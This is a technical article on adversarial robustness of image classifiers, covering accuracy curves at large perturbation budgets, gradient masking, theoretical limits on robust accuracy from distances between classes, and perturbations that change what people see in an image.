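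The adversarially trained models did much better in this comparison. The gradient-free attack 𝒩ATTACK, with up to 20,000 queries per image, reduced accuracy to 48.6% on the standard adversarially trained model and 55.8% on TRADES. Both figures are within a percentage point of the accuracy under the gradient-based attack, so neither model shows the warning sign of a black-box attack clearly outperforming a white-box one.

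### A series of budgets up to 64/255

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* reports accuracy at larger budgets than most papers do. Its defence adds a second network to a standard image classifier. For each image, this network produces a matrix that corrects the classifier's label probabilities. The two networks were trained together on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the combined model's accuracy under 40-step PGD.

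| Budget | Accuracy | Average loss per 1/255 since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.72% | – |
| 8/255 | 44.83% | 4.7 points |
| 16/255 | 26.59% | 2.3 points |
| 32/255 | 14.66% | 0.7 points |
| 64/255 | 8.12% | 0.2 points |

The accuracy curve has no abrupt change at the training budget. On average, it falls fastest before 8/255 and flattens steadily afterwards. Each doubling of the budget from 8/255 onwards removes between 41% and 45% of the remaining accuracy. On a plot with a linear horizontal axis, this decline looks more and more like a plateau at large budgets, although accuracy is still falling.

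The last value is below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. Accuracy under attack can fall below chance because the attacker chooses a perturbation for each image to make the model mislabel it. A model that gave every image the same label would score 10% at every budget, since no perturbation could change its answer.

The tail of this curve is surprisingly high, with 14.66% accuracy at 32/255, compared with 1% for the adversarially trained model in the study by Shaeiri and colleagues. Their attack used 200 steps instead of 40, which may explain part of the difference. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* gives one PGD step size, 0.007. If it applied at every budget, 40 steps could move a pixel value by at most 0.28. At 64/255 (about 0.25), that is enough to get from the original value to the edge of the permitted range, but not from one edge to the other.

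The defence itself may also be harder to attack with gradients. At the training budget, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, so the PGD figure there is at least 5 points too high. The gap was much larger between two ℓ2 attacks with the same stated budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack left 43.17% accuracy and DDN left 10.63%, so Carlini and Wagner's must have missed adversarial examples on about a third of the test images. On a plain adversarially trained model, each attack left less than 0.1% accuracy.

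### Common features and differences between datasets

In the ℓ∞ curves of adversarially trained models, accuracy is typically at least as high within the training budget as at its edge, and it keeps falling beyond that. The standard CIFAR-10 model of Shaeiri and colleagues had almost zero accuracy by four times the training budget. In the eight-model benchmark, iterative attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained models to zero.

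Where accuracy starts to fall, and how steeply, depends on the dataset, so multiples of the training budget are a poor guide to how far an evaluator should extend the curve. Twice the training budget is 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where a robust model can still classify a fair share of images correctly. On MNIST it is 0.6, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The rate of decline also varies between models trained on the same dataset. Scionis and colleagues found changes of rank among much stronger defences in 2026, so such differences have not disappeared. An evaluator should therefore compare a suspect curve with curves from the same dataset, and if possible from models with similar accuracy and a similar training budget.

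### Training at a larger budget

The obvious way to keep accuracy high at a larger budget is to train at that budget. Shaeiri and colleagues took a model already adversarially trained at the usual budget and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at a larger one. All accuracies below were measured under 200-step PGD.

| CIFAR-10 training budget | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
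|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Each increase in the training budget lowered accuracy on unaltered images and raised it at large perturbations. Training at 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points and raised it at 16/255 by 14. With training at 32/255, the loss on unaltered images was 54 points and the gain at 32/255 was only 15. Training at 32/255 is hard to justify for most purposes, because the model then misclassifies two out of three unaltered images.

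On MNIST, training with a larger budget moved the sharp drop in accuracy to larger perturbations without visibly reducing accuracy at smaller ones. After further training at 0.4, the model still classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4, where the original model's accuracy was only 15%.

These results make a flat curve harder to interpret as a warning sign. The CIFAR-10 model trained at 32/255 loses only 17 points of accuracy between 0 and 32/255, while the standard model loses 86. An evaluator who did not know the training budget might take the flatter curve as a sign of gradient masking. It could equally come from training that made the model's predictions rarely change but removed most of its accuracy.

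There is limited evidence that this curve is accurate. Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on their CIFAR-10 models, on the grounds that accuracy was already low at large budgets. They plotted the loss around test images and saw no sudden jumps for the models trained at 16/255 and 32/255, but such plots cover only a few directions around a few images, so they cannot rule out gradient masking.

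The MNIST models passed a wider set of tests, including black-box, gradient-free and brute-force attacks. Shaeiri and colleagues also report a gain under ℓ2. At a budget of 5, accuracy was about 60% for the model trained at 0.4 and 30% for the one trained at 0.3. This result is less convincing because it relies on 125 steps of PGD, the attack that had overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, and because perturbations of this size can change the digit a person sees.

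### Why training can fail at large budgets

Shaeiri and colleagues needed two stages because training directly at a large budget did not work. On MNIST, adversarial training from random weights could not reduce the loss sufficiently at budgets above about 0.35, even on the training images. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Mądry and colleagues had seen a related failure in small networks at the ordinary budget of 0.3. When trained against PGD, these networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately.

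Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, published in 2020, explain how a large budget can favour such a constant classifier. They prove that for a linear model, once the budget is large enough, the lowest adversarial loss occurs when all the weights are zero. One of their illustrations, a model with a single weight θ and a single input x = 1, is enough to show why. Its loss is

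$$g(x,\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{\theta x}\right)$$

so without an attacker, the loss shrinks as θ becomes more negative. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker's best reply to a negative θ is to lower x to 0.4. The loss still shrinks as θ becomes more negative, only more slowly, so training can make progress. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2, which reverses its sign. A more negative θ now increases the loss, and so does a more positive one. The best choice is θ = 0, and the model's output no longer depends on its input.

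The same example shows why optimisation becomes harder. The attacker changes direction when θ passes through zero, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps there, from 0.2 to 0.8 at a budget of 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 at a budget of 1.2. Similarly, a small update to a network with millions of weights can change which perturbation is worst, and the gradient used for training then changes abruptly. Liu and colleagues show that these changes can be larger at larger budgets.

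The proof about constant classifiers does not extend to deep networks, so Liu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in experiments. They trained CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, models with larger budgets had smaller gradients, moved less far from their initial weights and reduced their training error more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, models with larger budgets had larger gradients, which suggests that their weights had not settled. These results support the proposed mechanism, but the experiments stopped at the usual training budget of 8/255, so they do not show directly what happens at 16/255 or 32/255.

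Liu and colleagues also describe how a deep network can become constant. Adversarial training tends to produce neurons that output zero for every input, because a perturbation cannot affect them. If every neuron in a layer does this, no information about the image gets past that layer. The gradient cannot pass back through it either, so the earlier layers stop learning. This usually happens in narrow networks trained at large budgets.

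If the difficulty is escaping the initial weights, a better starting point should help, and the two-stage method of Shaeiri and colleagues supports this. They plotted the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. With random initial weights, the loss curve became less regular as the budget grew. With weights already trained at a smaller budget, the loss fell much more smoothly. Weights from ordinary training did not help, so the starting model needed some robustness already.

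Raising the budget gradually is another option. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues increased it by 0.01 per epoch and reached 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, several such schedules gave poor accuracy or led to overfitting. After a warm-up, Liu and colleagues raised and lowered the budget in cycles, and they report better robust accuracy than with a fixed budget.

### An impossible result at 0.5

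The success at 0.4 on MNIST shows that a robust model did exist, so the earlier failure was a problem of optimisation. At a budget of 0.5, however, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all pixels to 0.5, so no classifier can do much better than 10%. Yet when Shaeiri and colleagues trained a model at 0.5 with the two-stage method, its accuracy was 80% under the PGD settings used in training.

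They then strengthened the attack. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%. A version with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself, not just its sign, reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The grey square was available for every image, so even this attack missed some adversarial examples. The same two attacks did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the model trained at 0.4.

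The model had apparently learned to defeat only the particular attack used in training. Shaeiri and colleagues compare it to models trained on one-step attacks, which can withstand those attacks but fail against PGD. To test this explanation, they trained another model at 0.5 against 200 PGD steps of 0.005. Its final training loss was 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the first model, and its accuracy under the same 200-step attack was only 30%. The new model was also vulnerable to the weaker attack that the first had resisted. They believe that no model could be trained at 0.5 against a sufficiently accurate attack.

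Adversarial training can therefore cause gradient masking as well as robustness, and a large training budget makes this more likely if the attack's settings are too weak for that budget. In this case, a basic limit on accuracy exposed the problem. No such limit applied at a budget of 0.4, where the evidence for the model's robustness is that many different attacks failed.

### A separate budget for each image

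All of these methods apply one budget to every training image at any given moment. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that this is unlikely to be the best choice, because some images are naturally closer to another class than others. A budget that is too small gives the model too little robustness, and one that is too large reduces its accuracy. Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works with each image's margin, the distance d\*(x) from which the true curve is built:

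$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} J_\theta(x_j, y_j)$$

Here S⁺ contains the images that the model classifies correctly, and S⁻ contains those it misclassifies. Training maximises the margin d_θ, up to a cap d_max, for images in S⁺ and minimises an ordinary classification loss J for images in S⁻. The parameter β sets the balance between these two objectives.

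The average margin equals the area under the true accuracy curve, so the first sum in effect increases that area up to a budget of d_max. Standard adversarial training instead focuses on accuracy at a single budget.

To increase an image's margin, Ding and colleagues find the smallest perturbation that fools the model and adjust the weights to reduce the loss at that point. They prove that this increases the margin if the adjustment is small enough. They also show that standard adversarial training with a fixed budget increases a lower bound on the margin when the budget is smaller than the margin. With a larger budget, it increases only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not increase.

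Ding and colleagues report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMA models had higher average accuracy over a range of budgets than models given standard adversarial training. MMA models also matched the best standard adversarially trained models with carefully chosen budgets, and ensembles of such models. The method uses an attack to estimate each margin, so an attack that overestimates margins would distort both training and evaluation. An MMA model has no single training budget beyond which its accuracy should start to fall. The nearest equivalent is d_max, but the margins of many images may never reach it.

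## Limits on accuracy that bind every classifier

No classifier can reach 80% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, so Shaeiri and colleagues could dismiss that result without finding the missing adversarial examples. Because such limits depend only on the images and their labels, an evaluator can use them to recognise some failed attacks without knowing anything about the model.

### The grey image

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey image, and the classifier has to give that image some label. If the label is 7, the attacker can get every other digit mislabelled, so only the sevens can be robust. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the share of the most common class, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

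Random guessing does not raise this limit. Suppose the classifier gives the grey image label i with probability h_i. Under attack, its chance of labelling an image of class i correctly is at most h_i. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so its accuracy over ten equally common classes is at most 10%.

The limit can apply at smaller budgets if the images have less contrast. If every pixel value in a dataset lay between 0.2 and 0.8, a budget of 0.3 could turn every image a uniform grey.

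### Two images with different labels

At smaller budgets, the attacker may still be able to make two particular images identical. Let x and x′ be images with different labels, and let m be their midpoint, in which each pixel value is the average of the two originals. In any norm,

$$\|x-m\| = \|x'-m\| = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x'\|$$

Suppose two images x and x′ have different correct labels and are at most 2ε apart. An attacker with a budget of ε can turn either of them into their midpoint m, which is a valid image because the average of two pixel values between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. Any label the classifier gives m is wrong for at least one of the two images, so at most one of them can be robust at ε. Two such images conflict at that budget.

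For example, suppose each image is a single pixel, and the data consist of one image with value 0.2, labelled "dark", and one with value 0.8, labelled "light". With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can move the first anywhere from 0 to 0.45 and the second anywhere from 0.55 to 1. A classifier that divides the range at 0.5 gets both right. With a budget of 0.3, the two ranges meet at 0.5, and no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

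The limit is therefore 100% for budgets below 0.3 and 50% for budgets of 0.3 and above, but no single classifier reaches it at every budget. The classifier that divides the range at 0.5 has 0% accuracy above 0.3. A classifier that labels everything "light" has 50% accuracy at every budget, including those below 0.3.

Dividing the range at 0.4 makes the light image more robust and the dark one less so, with smallest adversarial perturbations of about 0.4 and 0.2. These still add up to 0.6, the distance between the images. For any classifier that labels both unaltered images correctly,

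$$d^*(x) + d^*(x') \le \|x-x'\|$$

because the label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two images, and both have adversarial examples at least as close as that point.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers that output probabilities. Under attack, the probability that a classifier labels x correctly is at most the probability it assigns to x's label at the midpoint between x and x′, and the same holds for x′. The two images have different labels, so these probabilities sum to at most 1, and randomising can divide success between the images but cannot raise the total above 1.

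Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a converse, that without conflicts no limit below 100% can hold for every classifier. If all images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can reach a robust accuracy of 100% at ε by giving each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. A perturbed image is at most ε from its original and more than ε from every image with another label, so the nearest image always has the right label.

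However, this classifier has to know the test images in advance. To check that neural networks could do the same, Yang and colleagues trained some on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 99.99% accurate under attack at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with 52.32% for the best network they trained without the test images. The low accuracy of real defences at this budget therefore comes from the difficulty of generalising to new images, and possibly from other limitations of training, but not from conflicts between classes.

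### Measured distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from some of ImageNet's classes). Half the smallest distance in a dataset is the smallest budget at which two of its images conflict.

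| Dataset | Smallest distance | First conflict | Half the average distance | Usual training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.495 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.240 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.246 | 0.005 |

All four training budgets are below the first conflict. On CIFAR-10, the first conflict occurs at about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. The margin is much smaller on MNIST, where the first conflict is only 23% above the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for their MNIST comparison, which makes the margin look larger.

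The smallest distance can depend on a single pair of images, so one labelling error can change it. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, so the two copies conflict even at a budget of zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one other bad example from the 73,257 training images before calculating the distance in the table. They also left out three duplicated images in Restricted ImageNet, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. A few such errors have almost no effect on the highest possible accuracy.

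Conflicts at tiny budgets are more common in some other kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examines 13 datasets and calculates how many examples one would have to remove from each to leave a minimum distance between classes. Eight datasets needed no removals. In the worst case, only 68% of the examples could stay, even with a required separation r of just 0.00001. The examples that a classifier gets right under attack can't conflict with one another, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 68% on that dataset at a budget of 0.00001. The paper finds these conflicts mostly in datasets whose features were converted to binary values.

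### From pairs to a whole dataset

An evaluator can bound accuracy on a whole dataset by pairing off conflicting images so that no image belongs to more than one pair. Each pair contains at least one image that is not robust, so with k pairs among n images, robust accuracy is at most 1 − k/n.

Suppose a dataset has six one-pixel images, with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 in the dark class and 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9 in the light class. The largest possible number of conflicting pairs grows with the budget:

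| Budget | Conflicting pairs | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 to just under 0.175 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.175 to just under 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.3 and above | 3 | 50% |

The calculated limit depends on which images the evaluator pairs. At a budget of 0.2, an evaluator who pairs 0.45 with 0.55 cannot form a second pair, and gets a limit of 83%. Pairing 0.2 with 0.55 and 0.45 with 0.8 gives the correct limit of 67%. A classifier that divides the range at 0.5 reaches this limit, because it classifies the four outer images correctly whatever the attacker does.

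Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that with two equally common classes, the best pairing always gives the exact limit. They match each image in one class with an image in the other, at a cost of 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they do not. If C is the average cost of the cheapest matching, then

$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{1-C}{2}$$

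At a budget of 0.2 in the example, two of the three matched pairs conflict, so C and the lowest possible error are both 1/3. Optimal transport is the theory of such least-cost matchings, including those between continuous distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses it to derive limits for every classifier.

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, which on MNIST were the digits 3 and 7. Under ℓ∞, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it rose to 50%. They found the same on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error became positive only after 0.2, which is 51/255 and more than six times the usual training budget. This is larger than the budget at which the first conflict appears in the full dataset, as one would expect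 with only two classes and 4,000 images.

The distances measured by Yang and colleagues give a similar estimate for all ten MNIST digits. No ℓ∞ distance can exceed 1, and the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is 0.990. The average shortfall from 1 is 0.01, so at most 5% of the images can have a shortfall of 0.2 or more. Only those images can conflict with another at a budget of 0.4. The limit at 0.4 is therefore at least 95% on the training images, which is above the 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured on MNIST at this budget. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the limit falls to about 10%.

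With more than two classes, pairs of images may not tell the whole story. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, consider every set S of images that all have different labels and can all be turned into the same image. If q_v is the probability that the classifier labels image v correctly under attack, and p_v is the image's share of the data, the highest possible accuracy is

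$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{v \in S} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every } S$$

If an attacker can turn three equally common images from three classes into the same image, the highest possible accuracy on them is one third, and a classifier that always gives the same label achieves it. If the attacker can do this for any two of the images but not for all three at once, a randomised classifier can reach 50% by being right half the time on each. The second case cannot arise under ℓ∞, where the attacker can move each pixel value within an interval. If every two of the three intervals for a pixel overlap, all three have a value in common.

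### Limits under ℓ2

Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. They consider any claim of a median perturbation larger than 9 infeasible, because the attacker could always replace the digit with that nearest image, which an accurate model would label differently.

The midpoint argument halves the budget at which conflicts arise. At least half the digits conflict with some other image at 4.5, the budget at which PGD found no adversarial examples for the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues. The conflicts make that result suspicious but do not prove it wrong, since many digits could share the same few nearest neighbours. A classifier might then be robust on most digits but not on those few. An evaluator would have to match conflicting images in pairs, using each image only once, to get a firm limit.

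Dai and colleagues calculated ℓ2 limits for the full ten-class training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. At a budget of 2.0, the lowest possible error was zero on both, while the best certified models on a leaderboard had errors of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, there were 3 million sets of three images in which the attacker could make all three identical, but these sets did not change the calculated limit. The number of such sets is therefore a poor guide to the limit, because a few images can belong to many sets.

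### The constant classifier

These limits cap accuracy, whereas the rule about unbounded attacks requires it to reach zero eventually. Athalye and colleagues write that with unbounded distortion "any classifier should have 0% robustness to attack". A classifier that labels every input as a 7 is a counterexample, because its true accuracy curve is flat at 10%.

Gradient masking does not cause this plateau. The model's gradients are zero everywhere, but the attack misses nothing on the sevens, because they have no adversarial examples. The model still shows both budget-related warning signs, since an unbounded attack leaves 10% accuracy and a larger budget never brings more success. Such models occur in practice, as with the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD.

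Carlini and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that an unbounded attacker can replace the input with an instance of another class. This works only if the model gives the replacement a different label. The rule survives with that condition added:

If a deterministic model gives at least two different labels to valid inputs, an unbounded attack should succeed on every image.

An unbounded attacker can reduce a model's accuracy to zero if the model uses at least two labels. When the model labels two inputs differently, at least one of those labels is wrong for any given image, and the attacker can replace the image with the input that receives the wrong label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0 is enough to turn any image into any other. A deterministic model must use at least two labels if its accuracy on unaltered images exceeds the share of the most common class.

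The restriction to deterministic models is necessary. A model that guesses uniformly at random uses all ten labels, but its expected accuracy is 10% at every budget because the input has no effect on its guesses. Against a randomised model, the attacker can at best find the input where the correct label is least likely, and the model may still output that label with a probability above zero.

The corrected rule also resolves the inconsistency in the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues about where the curve should end. Under ℓ∞, accuracy can be at most 10% at a budget of 0.5, and it must be zero at 1.0 for a deterministic model that uses more than one label.

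Between these budgets, even a model that is accurate on unaltered images can have a true plateau. Suppose an MNIST model labels every input within 0.7 of a training image of an 8 as an 8, and gives any other input the label of the nearest training image. Training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, so the model classifies all of them correctly when they are unaltered. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn an image of any digit other than 8 into the grey image, which the model labels an 8. The 8s remain robust up to 0.7, so accuracy on the training images stays at about 10% from 0.5 to 0.7 without any gradient masking.

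### Measured accuracy above a limit

When a measured curve lies above one of these limits, the attack must have missed adversarial examples. The 80% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured at a budget of 0.5 was at least 70 points too high, give or take small differences in class size. At budgets below 0.5, a limit counts as proof only if the evaluator calculates it from the images under attack. A conflict between a test image and a training image does not limit test accuracy, because the classifier could be right about the test image and wrong about the training image.

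Many false claims of robustness report accuracies below these limits, so this test cannot detect them. For example, thermometer encoding was originally reported to reach 50% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 images with different labels that conflict at a budget of 0.031, so conflicts alone would not have ruled out even 100%.

An evaluator who finds measured accuracy above the limit can supply the missing adversarial examples by hand. At a budget of 0.5, testing the grey image is enough, and at smaller budgets, the evaluator can test the midpoint of each conflicting pair. This brings the measured curve down to the limit but does not reveal why the attack failed. Shaeiri and colleagues could not have known from the 80% figure alone whether PGD had taken too few steps or the model had learned to defeat it.

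## When a perturbed image loses its original label

An evaluator plotting a robustness curve marks an answer as correct only if it matches the label of the unaltered image. This is fair as long as the attacked image still shows what the label names. With a large enough budget, however, an attacker can turn a picture of a frog into one that most people would call a deer, and a model that answers "deer" is then marked wrong. The limits derived from distances between classes don't reveal this problem, because they also rely on the labels of the unaltered images.

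### Three outcomes of a perturbation

A label-changing perturbation is one after which people would no longer give the input its original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express this with a labelling oracle, an imaginary function O that returns the label people would give to any input, or the symbol ⊥ if they would give it none. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x with the label y, there are three possible outcomes:

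- The image still shows its class, so O(x + δ) = y.
- The image shows no recognisable class, so O(x + δ) = ⊥.
- The image shows another class, so O(x + δ) is a label other than y.

A good model labels a perturbed image by what it now shows, even if that is no longer the original class. If people can't recognise anything in the image, no label is right, but an ordinary classifier still has to choose one, and it is marked correct only if it happens to choose the original. People sometimes disagree about what an image shows, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding when the label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues required at least 70% of their judges to agree on a new label.

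A perturbation can be obvious without changing the label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes overlaid with geometric masks. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, although these masks were among the most effective attacks on some of the models tested. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) measured whether people noticed perturbations, not whether they could still name what the images showed. It asked 330 people to spot perturbed images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

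The definition also assumes an input that people can inspect. A perturbed image is still an image, but Carlini and colleagues note that language has discrete inputs. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. If an attacker shifts those numbers slightly, the result usually matches no token. People cannot read such an input, so they cannot label it, and a budget for embeddings has no direct counterpart to the point at which a frog becomes a deer.

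### Why size alone does not decide the outcome

One perturbation can replace the object in an image while another of the same norm is imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet photographs of a goldfinch and a hermit crab. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19, and replacing the crab with a strawberry took one of 22. Random perturbations of the same sizes were imperceptible.

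The effect of an ℓ2 perturbation of a given size depends on how the attacker distributes it. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, a perturbation of 19 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.05. If the attacker concentrates it on a square of 44 × 44 pixels, it changes each value there by about 0.25, which may be enough to redraw a small object.

An ℓ∞ budget prevents this concentration, but the attacker can still coordinate the direction of the changes. Suppose the attacker changes 100 neighbouring values by 16/255 each. If all the values go up, the average brightness of the patch rises by 16/255. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel and the average typically moves by only 1.6/255. Coordinated changes can also form a recognisable pattern, which random changes of the same size do not. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a patterned perturbation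 of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Gaussian noise made images unrecognisable faster than designed perturbations of the same magnitude. The paper reverses the usual attack by searching for large, visible perturbations that make an image hard for people to recognise but leave the model's correct answer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for people, fell to about 49%. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than the attacked model.

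The budget at which an image loses its label also depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Contrast is a likely reason. An attacker with a budget of ε can reverse any difference in brightness smaller than 2ε by darkening the lighter area and lightening the darker one. Black and white differ by 1 on MNIST, which is too much for a budget of 0.3 to reverse. Much of the detail in a colour photograph has a contrast below 0.4, so a budget of 0.2 can reverse it.

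Addepalli and colleagues propose the same explanation for differences between images within a dataset. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, high-contrast images remained recognisable at budgets that made low-contrast images look different. They treat perturbations up to 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10 but only up to 4/255 on SVHN, where many images have low contrast. They base this on inspecting example images, not on a study of how people label them.

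### How people label CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that some lose their original label even at 8/255. Their model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 classified those 2,629 images and rated their confidence in each answer. The three people did this in batches of 100 over several days, then classified the unaltered versions.

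The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, since the model had, which would give people an average of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly and would score 85.31% when calculated in the same way.

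Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer perceptibly shows its labelled class. They accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. They describe 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, because the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The perturbation seemed to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no object clearly.

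They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises both scores:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The gap between the model and people is about 17 points either way, but invalid images account for about 28% of the model's 2,629 errors.

These estimates are rough. Three colleagues are a small and unusual sample, and any mistakes on the 7,371 images they did not see would lower the 90.46%. On the other hand, the attack did not cause all of the 9.5 points that people lost. The reported figures imply that the three people scored below 90% even on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so some of these were hard to recognise before the attack. The attack itself accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 points.

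The figure of 727 also does not include every image that could lose its original label at 8/255, because AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool the model, not people. An attacker who tried to change the label that people give might succeed more often.

Whether an attack changes what people see also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who found that perturbations made with non-robust models fooled people only when they had little time to look, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that perturbations fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. Non-robust models react to patterns that mean nothing to people, whereas fooling a robust model requires changing features that people also rely on. This may be why Addepalli and colleagues, whose models had between 50% and 58% accuracy at 8/255, saw only label-preserving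 perturbations at that budget, while Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images with a stronger model.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Within a budget of 8/255, attacks tailored to the defence turned a house into what both people and the model called a road, and a sea into a mountain. Both count as successful attacks under the usual benchmark. Individual examples like these don't show how often this happens, but they support the conclusion that a perturbation within 8/255 can make the original label wrong.

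Bartoldson and colleagues found the same limit using scaling laws, formulas they fitted to many adversarially trained models to predict accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of training data. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, close to their estimate for people, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. The agreement is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond any model they trained, and invalid images may not be the only reason for the limit.

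A perturbed image can stop clearly matching its label during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse after a 10-step PGD attack of the kind used to train their model. The perturbed image looks like a dog, a horse or a mixture of the two, but its training label is still "horse".

### Models that are too insensitive

Training on images that no longer match their labels can teach a model to ignore changes that people would notice. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when the budget is too large. They distinguish sensitivity adversarial examples, where the model changes its answer although the image still shows its original class, from invariance adversarial examples, where the image shows another class but the model keeps its old answer. Robust accuracy measures only sensitivity errors, on the assumption that every perturbation within the budget preserves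 the label.

For an image x with the label y, the smallest perturbation that gives it another class has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

The distance ε\*(x) resembles d\*(x), the distance from which the true curve is built, but uses people's labels in place of the model's. By the definition of robustness, a model that is robust on x at a budget larger than ε\*(x) must give the original label to an image that shows something else.

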